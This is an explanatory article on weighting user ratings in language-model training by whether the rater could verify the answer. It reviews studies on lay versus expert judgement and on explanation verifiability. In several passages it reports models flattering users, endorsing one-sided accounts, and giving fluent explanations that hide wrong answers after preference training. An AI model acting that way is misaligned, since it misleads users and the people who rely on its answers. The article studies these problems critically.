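# Weighting user feedback by whether the rater could have checked the answer

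## How user ratings are used to train language models

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they show it examples of good answers and then adjust it according to judgements of its own answers. Some of those judgements come from paid annotators. Others come from users of the released model, whose responses to its answers, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two drafts or an irritated reply, are called deployment feedback.

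Users are numerous, and they ask about things that no annotation team would think of. But they often ask because they do not know the answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may not be able to judge the reply well, yet their thumbs-up can be pooled with a pharmacist's. One proposed remedy is for the developer to estimate, for each rating, how well the user could judge that answer, and to weight the rating accordingly in training.

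### What users leave behind

The simplest signal is a thumbs up or down. Google's *Feedback*, the policy for its AI Studio tool, covers thumbs, written comments and votes between two responses shown side by side. Google stores this feedback with the prompts, the responses, any uploaded files and the identity of the model that wrote the answer. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a rating makes the entire conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* has a similar rule, with storage for up to five years, but the company removes the link to the user's ID and does not combine the feedback with that user's other conversations. This seems to make it hard to track how well a given person has rated in the past. None of the three companies says it records whether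 the user checked the answer, though a comment or a later message may reveal this.

Users rarely rate answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that the user can attach to an answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, cautions that users who give a thumbs up or down are self-selected and may do so mostly when an answer was notably good or bad.

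Follow-up messages are far more plentiful. For *WildFeedback* (2024), Shi, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks and praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as requests for revision and complaints of factual error. About 12.8% of the conversations contained at least one sign, with dissatisfaction appearing in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that feedback made up more than half of users' messages at later turns in 109 conversations annotated turn by turn. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of all conversations and the second is a share of messages late in long ones, which people presumably continue because something has gone wrong.

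Some signals come from users' behavior rather than their stated opinions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's social chat models, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) include whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a code editor, track whether an edit by the company's coding model stays in the user's code. An edit that stays has probably survived some use, which can't be said of most answers that get a thumbs-up.

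### From a click to a changed model

The usual route from judgements to a changed model has several steps, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in statistical terms. Developers start with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. They collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. From these they train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

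P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to choose either answer. If A's score is higher by 1, they choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities.

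The formula has no term for the person who chose. As Liu et al. point out, it assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, when in practice they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and the same person may be reliable on one kind of prompt and unreliable on another. Suppose that half the raters can check the answers and pick the correct one 95% of the time, while the other half cannot check and pick it only 30% of the time, because the wrong answer reads better. Fitted to the checkers' choices alone, the formula would score the correct answer 2.9 points higher than the wrong one. Fitted to the pooled choices, 62.5% of which are for the correct answer, it would score it only about 0.5 points higher. More ratings from the same mix of raters would make the 0.5 estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2.9.

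Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer rather than a pair, so developers train a classifier to predict whether an answer will get a thumbs-up. Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by using single ratings instead of pairs. They took an open dataset of paired preferences, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled the remaining one as accepted or rejected. A classifier trained on these answers came within about 3% of the accuracy of a model trained on the full pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. This is reassuring about the format, but the labels were not real users' clicks, so the test shows little about the quality of real ratings. Real ratings are also harder to interpret, because a thumbs-up at the end of a long conversation may be a reaction to something much earlier.

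The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Without this penalty, training tends to produce answers that score well for bad reasons.

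Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. For each pair, with A the chosen answer and B the rejected one, it minimises

−log σ( β × [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, β is a constant that governs how closely the model stays to its starting point, and σ(z) is the function 1/(1 + e^−z) from the formula above. The loss falls when the model makes A more likely relative to B than it was at the start. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the change in log-probability standing in for the score, and so DPO takes over the same assumption about raters.

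Users' follow-up messages can be turned into pairs of preferred and rejected answers or used to train the model more directly. Shi and colleagues treat the answer that drew a complaint as the rejected one and have GPT-4 write a preferred one from a summary of what the user seemed to want. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a more direct method that needs no second answer. In its example, a user asks for a plain yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a sentence, and objects. The method compares the probability of each word in the original answer with and without the objection in the context, and trains the model to give lower probability to the words that the objection makes less likely.

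Both methods assume the user's complaint is correct. This is reasonable when the complaint is about format, which is up to the user, but less so when a user "corrects" a fact that was already right. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on about 186,000 reactions from real conversations, encounters a similar problem because users often respond negatively when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. Correcting a small number of these labels clearly improved the reward model on safety tests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports mixed results from training on users' negative reactions.

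Developers differ in how much they trust user feedback. Cursor trains its model directly on user behaviour with reinforcement learning, and can release a new version as often as every five hours after checking it against a set of tests. At Meta, Nie and colleagues took their main reward from trained annotators. They tried five user signals, kept two (thumbs-up and continuing the conversation), and used those only to help select answers for the model to imitate. They judged such signals unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the classifier trained on thumbs-up ratings favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. Users also gave a thumbs-up as they said goodbye, which rewarded flattery.

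### Satisfaction and correctness

OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. It lists "are the answers correct" and "do users like them" among the questions behind the company's reward signals. A thumbs-up is evidence about both, but it does not show how much the rating reflects each.

Users are the authority on whether they liked an answer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, go further and call users "the best experts in judging the responses to their own queries". This seems right for much of what makes an answer useful, because users know what they meant by the question, how much detail they wanted and whether the tone grated. But they may not know whether the answer is correct. For example, someone who asks for a letter in Finnish because they don't know the language can't check the Finnish.

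There is evidence that instructions which protect a model's accuracy can lower users' approval of it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different sets of instructions. The versions included an "objective" one, told to put accuracy before agreement, and a "hard-sycophantic" one, told to agree even at the expense of the facts. When a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer on a test of truthfulness, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the model without special instructions 59.6%, and the hard-sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then used one version each to discuss policy questions or get comments on an email. They rated the objective version as significantly less satisfying and less respectful than the others. The participants did not rate the answers used to measure accuracy, and their tasks mostly had no answer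 key, so the study does not show that users approved of false answers.

People who look at the same conversation may be judging different things. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examines assistants that guide people through recipes and household repairs. Outside annotators' ratings of dialogue quality correlated fairly well with one another (0.70) but poorly with the ratings of the users who had taken part (0.24). The annotators were stricter. They may have caught faults that the users missed, or they may have missed what the dialogue was like for someone doing the task, and the correlations don't show which.

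### Rater competence

How well a rating indicates correctness depends on how often the rater approves right answers and how often the same rater approves wrong ones. Rater competence is the first rate minus the second.

competence = P(approve | right) − P(approve | wrong)

A value of zero means the rating provides no evidence about correctness, however sincere it is. A negative value, which can occur when a rater holds a common misconception, means approval is evidence that the answer is wrong. The definition is partly hypothetical because it compares how likely one rater would be to approve a particular answer if it were right and if it were wrong, but any given answer is only one or the other. In practice, one has to estimate these probabilities from similar people and similar answers.

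Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right. An easy approver gives a thumbs-up to 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 72 right ones and 16 wrong ones get a thumbs-up, so an answer this person approves has a 72/88, or about 82%, chance of being right, up from 80% before the rating. A checker approves 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, or 76 right answers and 2 wrong ones, which raises the chance to 76/78, or about 97%. The table also includes a sparing approver, who rarely clicks thumbs-up. In the table, any answer without a thumbs-up counts as a thumbs-down.

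| Rater | Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | Competence | Chance answer is right after thumbs-up | Chance answer is right after thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy approver | 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 82% | 67% |
| Checker | 95% | 10% | 0.85 | 97% | 18% |
| Sparing approver | 15% | 5% | 0.10 | 92% | 78% |

The sparing approver and the easy approver have the same competence, but a thumbs-up from the sparing approver deserves much more weight. Competence is a useful summary of how well a rater can tell answers apart, but a developer deciding how much weight to give a particular click needs both of the underlying rates.

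Competence differs from general expertise. A cardiologist is an expert but may be no better than anyone else at judging an answer about inheritance tax. Competence also differs from attentiveness, because a careful reader may have no way to check an answer. Cai and Li estimate attentiveness from users' choices between two models' answers, on a scale from random to careful. But in their model, a perfectly attentive user chooses an answer as often as the whole population would prefer it, and the population can be wrong.

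A rating's value as evidence of correctness depends on whether the rater could check the answer with the time, tools and explanation at hand. Someone who has never programmed can run a short script on a few copied files and see whether it renames them properly. An experienced programmer who skims the same script on a phone may approve it without noticing a bug.

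## How well experts and non-experts judge whether an answer is right

To test rater competence directly, researchers would show experts and non-experts the same answers, ask both groups which are right, and compare their verdicts with a gold label. A gold label is a verdict that researchers treat as true because it comes from an answer key, a test or careful expert review. Few studies do all of this. In many, experts judge correctness while non-experts report something closer to a thumbs-up, such as how helpful an answer seems or how confident they would feel following it. It is then hard to tell whether the non-experts missed the errors or noticed them and didn't mind. Their ratings do resemble deployment feedback, though, because nobody asks users to look for errors before they click.

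### Emotional support

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to the direct test. They collected Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to each post three times: without special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist. They then checked whether each reply soothed (comforted the writer), reframed (offered another way to see the situation) or endorsed (agreed with the writer about what happened or who was to blame). Endorsing isn't always wrong, since the writer may be right. But a model that sides with every writer is sycophantic, and may leave someone more convinced of a one-sided story.

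Two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the replies. Ninety-four American adults used a simplified version of the same checklist to rate a larger set of 90. Each adult rated the three replies to one post, so every reply received about three lay ratings. The agreement figures in the table run from about 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The last two columns compare the lay raters' majority verdict with the experts' verdict in cases where both experts agreed.

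| Behaviour | Agreement between lay raters | Agreement between the two experts | Agreement between lay average and expert average | Lay majority reports it when present | Lay majority reports it when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 86% | 41% |
| Reframing | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 67% | 20% |
| Endorsing | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 60% | 14% |

Individual lay raters barely agreed about endorsing, and their majority caught only 18 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked. Chi and colleagues conclude that ratings from ordinary users have a blind spot for endorsing. The last two columns suggest a milder problem, in which the lay majority recognised endorsing about as well as the other two behaviours but was more reluctant to report it. Subtracting the last column from the one before it, as in the definition of rater competence, gives almost the same result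 for soothing (0.45), reframing (0.47) and endorsing (0.46). The experts also agreed least about endorsing, so their labels are a less reliable standard for it than for the other two behaviours.

The overall helpfulness ratings are more worrying. On a scale from 0 to 4, lay raters gave the friend's replies 2.87, the therapist's 2.78 and the plain ones 2.73, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Yet across the full set of almost 9,000 replies, the friend endorsed more and reframed less than the therapist did. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn almost no preference between the two styles. The checklist, which users who click thumbs up or down don't have, brought out a difference that the overall ratings missed.

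Without a checklist, lay people and professionals can judge answers similarly. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) showed 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists pairs of answers to real questions from a counselling forum. In each pair, one answer came from a therapist and the other from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, and the participants did not know which was which. Both groups generally rated the models' answers higher for clarity, support, respect and overall liking. The therapists also tended to find them more professionally acceptable.

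The agreement is real, but it is mostly about the manner of the answers. The researchers had first made sure that no answer contained harmful content, which excluded the cases where professional knowledge would matter most. The therapists' high ratings also did not imply trust, since only about a quarter of them would recommend a language model to patients even for general information about mental health.

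### Technology-facilitated abuse

Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of phones, trackers or shared accounts to monitor or harass someone, often a partner. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) examined advice on it from four chatbots, two of them built for victims of partner abuse. Two researchers graded 268 answers, consulting about three authoritative sources for each question, and found 86% of the answers lacking in accuracy, completeness or safety. In a typical mistake, a chatbot recommended a VPN to someone who feared spyware on their phone. A VPN hides a user's internet address but does nothing about spyware already on the device.

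The researchers then asked 114 survivors of such abuse to rate five answers each for how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be. The survivors' ratings did not differ significantly between the 22 answers that the experts considered perfect and the flawed ones. The survivors felt most confident about the answers from Aimee, one of the two specialised chatbots, although the experts judged 74% of its answers unsafe, the largest share for any of the four chatbots. The survivors also rated Aimee's answers the easiest to follow. With only four chatbots this could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if people's confidence depends on how manageable the advice seems.

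The result is weaker than it first appears because it rests on only 22 answers, so the study could have missed a moderate difference, as Prakash and colleagues acknowledge. The survivors were also not judging correctness, and someone can recognise good advice but doubt that they could carry it out. The two expert researchers tested their consistency by grading the same 30 answers. They agreed completely about accuracy, but they rated all 30 as fully accurate, so the test shows little about how consistently they would recognise inaccurate answers, and they later found many of those.

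### Medicine

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors' answers to 150 patient questions on the website HealthTap with a language model's answers to the same questions. Four physicians marked each of the model's answers as accurate, possibly accurate or inaccurate, and 44% were placed in a low-accuracy group. The researchers then ran three experiments with 300 lay participants in all. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or a model had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, participants rated answers without knowing the source. They found the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and said they would be likely to follow the advice.

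In one of the questions, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The model's answer was that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The doctor answered that it would not, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a drainage tube. A reader without medical training would see no sign of the error in the model's wording, and may even think its caution sounds responsible.

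The doctors' writing probably explains some of the result. Their answers were often terse and ungrammatical, and participants in the first experiment found the model's answers easier to understand. Participants rated the model's high-accuracy answers above the doctors' answers but did not clearly do so for its low-accuracy answers, so the ratings may have contained a little information about accuracy. The model is now old, and newer models make fewer medical mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are presumably harder for a lay reader to spot.

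People with medical training can find different errors in the same answers. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about drug treatment, using three evaluators classed as beginner, advanced and expert. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's 70 answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. They agreed poorly about which answers contained errors (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But when they chose the better of two answers, they preferred the physician's in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 cases.

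This is useful evidence for comparisons, because people can reliably choose the better answer even if they disagree about what is wrong with the worse one. However, the physicians' answers seem to have been much better than the chatbot's, and when developers ask people to choose between two drafts from the same model, the drafts will often be closer in quality. The study also had only one evaluator at each of the three levels of experience, so it cannot separate the effect of experience from the habits of those three people.

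*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compares ratings from ten lay people and five physicians. The lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete, and to trust Gemini's answers more when the physicians rated them more accurate. Fifteen raters are too few for a firm conclusion, but the two findings are compatible, because an accurate medical answer may be both harder to read and more convincing. If so, the relationship between lay ratings and accuracy would depend on whether the developer asks about trust or ease of reading.

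The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that patients often valued the extra detail in longer AI answers, while clinicians who checked such answers found occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors. If nearly all answers are right, a patient who approves everything will seldom approve a dangerous one. But that approval doesn't help a developer find the few wrong answers, which are the ones they would most like to correct.

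### Law

There is less evidence on law. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay people who did not know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. In a further experiment, they could tell the two apart more often than chance, but far from perfectly. Willingness to act measures how persuasive advice is. Preferring the model's advice was a mistake only if the lawyers' advice was better, so the preference alone does not show how often lay people miss a legal error.

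*Law at Your Fingertips* (2026), an interview study of people in China who look for legal information on video platforms, helps explain why lay people might miss an error. They were less aware than people who knew more law of the need to verify what they heard, were less willing to verify it, and had fewer ways to do so. Most could not easily consult a specialist. They also had trouble judging whether a suggestion suited their own situation, which matters because a statement of law can be correct in general but wrong for a particular case. The interviews concern advice from video creators, but someone who gets the same advice from a chatbot faces the same difficulty.

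### Programming and science

In an early study, Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions from the forum Stack Overflow with answers that people had written. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports that participants preferred ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, even though 52% of those answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style.

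Participants chose the human answer more often than not. The two figures do not show how often they preferred a wrong answer to a right one, because the 52% covers all of ChatGPT's answers, not just the ones they preferred. The ChatGPT of 2023 was also much worse at programming than current models. Later work has changed the task as well as the model. On BigCodeArena, for example, people can run the code before they vote.

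For science, the usual reference is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Experts in each field wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field then tried to answer them. Skilled people from other fields also tried and did far worse, even with unrestricted web access. The gap is partly due to the design, because the researchers wanted questions that outsiders could not answer by searching, so it does not represent scientific questions in general.

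GPQA also tested people's ability to answer questions, not to rate someone else's answers. Rating may be easier, since readers can follow an explanation they couldn't have produced, or harder, since a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can mislead them. Researchers now use GPQA mainly to test models, but it remains good evidence that access to a search engine doesn't make clever non-experts competent to judge answers.

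### What raters go by when they cannot check

People still rate answers they can't check, and Hosking and colleagues tried to find out what those ratings depend on. They used hidden instructions to make models answer either with caution and uncertainty or with authority. Crowdworkers then marked factual and other errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates. The crowdworkers underreported factual errors, more so in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

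The cautious answers are the clearest sign that tone misled people. Crowdworkers thought these answers contained more factual errors than answers in the model's normal style, but the researchers counted fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Ratings of overall quality followed the same pattern and correlated with ratings of assertiveness at 0.68, although better answers may also have sounded more assertive for good reasons.

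The crowdworkers were not very good judges of fact, but carelessness does not explain this. In a related experiment, the researchers sometimes slipped in an answer to a different question, and the crowdworkers rated it lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, even though they had been instructed to judge the facts regardless of the question. They seem to have formed a general impression first and let it influence their other ratings. Among the errors that affected overall ratings, a refusal to answer counted most, while factual errors counted for much less.

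The study is limited because the researchers, who had a hypothesis to test, used their own annotations as the standard. It also tested only models from 2023, on news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. But work on other features of answers suggests something similar. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

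Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, looked for such effects in 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They used the Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for the style of each answer. With the competing models and the other measured features held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. The figure was about 8% for length and 17% for varied vocabulary. These effects are modest, since 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 53%.

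When Zilinskas and colleagues analysed formatting by subject, bold text had its strongest association with winning in politics, law and health, and its weakest in education. Some of these groups are small, and the researchers warn against reading much into the order, so it is only weak evidence that people rely on formatting when they can't judge the content. Bold text was associated with 3% higher odds of winning when people had exchanged several messages with the models before voting, against 16% after a single question. Perhaps a longer conversation gives people better grounds for judging the answers. However, users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

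### Evidence in favour of lay ratings

The same votes contain the best evidence that lay judgements are useful. Most people who vote on Compar:IA are presumably not scientists, but as a group they tended to prefer the models that do well on questions written by scientists. Zilinskas and colleagues ranked the models by votes and compared the ranking with scores on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the GPQA questions for which experts supplied the answer key. The rank correlation was 0.75 across the 32 models with both results, and 0.72 for a broader index of ability covering 38 models.

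Correcting the ranking for style did not improve its match with GPQA Diamond. The correlation was 0.74 after correcting for formatting, and 0.66 after also correcting for length and language. The drop from the formatting correction is too small to distinguish from chance, but it does not support the idea that style only distorts votes. Better models may organise their answers better, in which case it is reasonable for voters to treat organisation as a clue to quality.

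Unreliable individual votes can still produce a good ranking of models. If voters choose the better of two models only 55% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the better model will win a majority of 1,000 votes more than 99.9% of the time. Training also pools many ratings, so some individual mistakes cancel out, but shared errors, such as trusting an assertive answer more than it deserves, do not.

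Some users are experts on what they ask about. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, checked the facts in 50 conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to language models and chose between their answers. One user knew a great deal about Italian comics and kept testing the model until it made something up. A general panel of experts might well have missed the fabrication. Another user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. Both users had firm opinions, so a developer could not have told which one was competent from how sure they sounded.

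Of the 50 conversations, 12 had answers with factual claims, and in 9 of these the researchers found at least one error. In two cases the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is too small to estimate how often users choose the more accurate answer, and the researchers do not report that figure. Many of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books attributed to real authors, and some were false statistics that even reputable reference works repeat. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale allowed themselves up to 30 minutes to check a single claim, and few users would spend that long before rating an answer. The researchers suggest that users choosing inaccurate answers may partly explain why newer models sometimes make up more facts than older ones.

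### When experts disagree

Comparisons between experts and lay people usually treat the expert as right. This is reasonable if experts independently reach the same verdict, but sometimes they don't. The two counsellors who coded emotional support agreed only moderately about endorsing, and the three evaluators of drug advice often disagreed about which answers contained errors. In such cases, a single expert's verdict is an informed opinion, and a lay rater who disagrees with one expert might agree with another.

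Agreement between raters is not enough to judge the quality of their work either. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five language models label 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system, using a list of 72 labels such as "Unit Planning". On average, any two of the people shared 52% of the labels that either had applied to a message, while a person and a model shared only 30%, so the models had done worse by the usual standard of agreement. A specialist in education then compared pairs of label sets without knowing who had produced them. In the 515 cases where the specialist preferred either a person's labels or a model's, they chose the person's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, which is no clear difference.

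Agreement among the people was a poor guide to whether their labels or the models' were better. On some labels, the people seem to have shared an error. For example, they agreed fairly well about when to apply a label for reading and writing skills, but when only one side had applied it, the specialist approved of the models' use 61% of the time and the people's 30%. On other labels, the people were right to differ from the models. For a label about teaching at several levels of difficulty, the specialist approved of the people's use 86% of the time and the models' 27%.

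The task was labelling messages rather than rating answers, and there was only one specialist, who may have had blind spots too. The finding is best taken as an example of how agreement can mislead. A developer without gold labels may be tempted to trust the raters who agree most with everyone else. If most raters share a misconception, that approach will give more weight to those who hold it and less to the few who know better.

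### Where the gap is large and where it is small

The subject of a question is only a rough guide to how much better experts judge the answer than non-experts do. A single medical answer can contain some claims that anyone can judge and others that require a specialist. It is more useful to ask what a person would need to know to notice a mistake.

Experts and non-experts should differ little in judging mistakes that are visible in the answer itself, such as refusing a request or ignoring the required format, because spotting these takes no special knowledge. When several of Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked the same answers, their agreement was 0.94 on whether the model had refused and 0.64 on whether it had got a fact wrong. Clarity and kindness are more a matter of taste, but readers can also judge them from the answer alone, which may be why the therapists and the public gave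 such similar ratings to answers about mental health.

Spotting other mistakes requires knowing the user's own circumstances, which the user may know better than the expert. In their comments on the advice about abuse, the survivors raised the fear of provoking their abuser 72 times. One pointed out that getting a separate phone plan would be difficult when a spouse was paying the bills, and that asking for one could start an argument. The experts, who had training and reference material to help them, also noticed that many answers lacked a warning about escalation. The survivors could draw on their own experience.

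The gap between experts and non-experts is probably largest when noticing a mistake takes knowledge that the answer does not supply, such as whether a VPN stops spyware or whether an operation treats a particular condition. This is probably also true of many legal and advanced scientific questions, though the legal studies do not measure how many errors people miss. For programming questions, the size of the gap can depend on whether the person runs the code. A person who asks how to take a new medicine can judge whether the instructions fit around their night shifts, but probably not whether the dose is right.

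## What lets a user check an answer

Verifiability is how well a given person can find out whether an answer is right, using the time, tools and explanation available to them. For example, a patient who can't tell whether the dose in a chatbot's answer is right might find out in a minute by reading the leaflet in the box. Their rating would then be much better evidence, even though the answer is the same and they know no more about medicine than before.

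How easily a user can check an answer depends partly on the question. Users can easily check a solved sudoku, but not a forecast for next year. The form of the answer also matters, because an itemised bill is easier to check than a total. Users also need enough time, since even a historian may miss a false date in a page of fluent prose if they spend only ten seconds on it.

### Measuring whether an explanation helps

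Chatbots usually explain their answers, and a reader who can't judge an answer directly may rely on the explanation. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called error verifiability, which is how well explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

The procedure starts with a model's answers to questions that have an answer key. A rater sees each question with only the final answer and judges whether it is correct. A rater then judges the same answer with the model's explanation included. The first verdict shows how hard the answer is to check without the explanation. Zhu and colleagues use that verdict and the answer key to sort the answers into four cells.

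| The answer is | Verdict without the explanation | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted, mistakenly | Exposes the error |
| Wrong | Rejected, correctly | Doesn't talk the rater into accepting it |
| Right | Rejected, mistakenly | Shows that the answer is right |
| Right | Accepted, correctly | Doesn't raise false doubts |

For each cell, they calculate the share of verdicts that are correct when the rater has the explanation. The score is the plain average of the four shares:

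v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

Each cell has equal weight, however many answers fall into it. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time without checking anything. With equal weights, this rater gets 0, 0, 1 and 1 in the four cells and scores 0.5, the same as someone tossing a coin. Sorting by the first verdict handles cases where a useless explanation accompanies an answer that was easy to check anyway. A rater who ignored every explanation and repeated the first verdict would get 0, 1, 0 and 1, and would also score 0.5.

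On this balanced set of answers, a score of v corresponds to a rater competence of 2v − 1, so a score of 0.75 corresponds to a competence of 0.5. The balance is artificial because half the weight goes to answers that mislead a rater who has no explanation, so competence on everyday answers could be quite different.

Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 university students who had passed a screening test in mathematics and English. The students judged answers to 40 competition-style problems, ten from each cell. Each student judged eight answers with the model's working and eight without, and had up to four minutes for each. They were not allowed to use scratch paper, calculators or search engines. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% with it. The gap is about four judgements out of some 150, too few to show that seeing the working does harm, but there is no sign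 that it helped.

These students could apparently work out most of the problems themselves. The results were different for three small language models that judged the same 40 answers. When they had to reply immediately and saw only the final answer, they were right 55.0% of the time, which is close to guessing. Their accuracy rose to 84.8% when they also saw the explanation, and to 85.0% when they saw no explanation but could first write out some brief reasoning of their own.

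### Explanations that hide mistakes

Zhu and colleagues used the three language models as raters in the rest of their experiments. The models' ratings had agreed only moderately with the students' (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so these results are a rough guide to how people would do.

One experiment followed an open model, Tulu 3.1, through its post-training. Training on preferences with DPO raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 65.9% to 82.2%, but its remaining mistakes were harder to catch. When raters had accepted a wrong answer shown without an explanation, seeing the explanation led them to the correct verdict 71.7% of the time before DPO and 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every explanation more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

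Another possible reason is that the mistakes left after DPO were probably on harder problems. Out of 200 problems, the model would have got about 68 wrong before DPO and 36 afterwards. The fall in the figure was also the largest among eight comparisons, which covered two models and four sets of questions. The figure fell in six of them and rose slightly in two.

The other cells support the idea that the explanations had become more persuasive in general. In all eight comparisons, raters were better after DPO at recognising right answers that they had rejected without an explanation, and the overall score rose in six of the eight. DPO seems to have made raters more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, which helps users when the answer is right but harms them when it is wrong.

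Zhu and colleagues also compared seven models and found that the more accurate ones were often harder to check. On GSM8K, the small model OLMo 2 was right 75.4% of the time and its explanations scored 0.760, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.9% of the time and its explanations scored 0.569. When raters had accepted a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3 without an explanation, they corrected their judgment in only 7% of cases after seeing the explanation. Exceptions included Llama 4 Maverick, which was 90.3% accurate on the harder problems of MATH500 and had the best score of any model there.

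The scores of the most accurate models depend on very few mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 was right on 98.5% of the MATH500 problems, which leaves about three wrong answers out of 200. Those three make up half of the score, so one error in the answer key could change it substantially. Still, a strong model's rare mistakes are plausibly harder to spot, and if so, users' thumbs-down would become a less reliable way to find them as models improve.

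### Notes and critiques

Clearer writing did not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, in a formal style or in simpler language, without changing the final answer. On GSM8K, each style lowered the score for all three models. They also added expressions of doubt to the models' least confident answers. This worked no better than adding doubt to every answer, because a model's confidence was often a poor indicator of whether its answer was wrong.

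Two methods did help, and both added information that the original explanation lacked. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares the answer with several other answers to the same question, notes where they differ, and rewrites the explanation to show which steps are doubtful. This raised the score on both sets of mathematics problems for all three models, by 0.024 to 0.083. It did not work reliably on factual questions, perhaps because a model can look for inconsistencies in a calculation but needs outside knowledge to check a fact.

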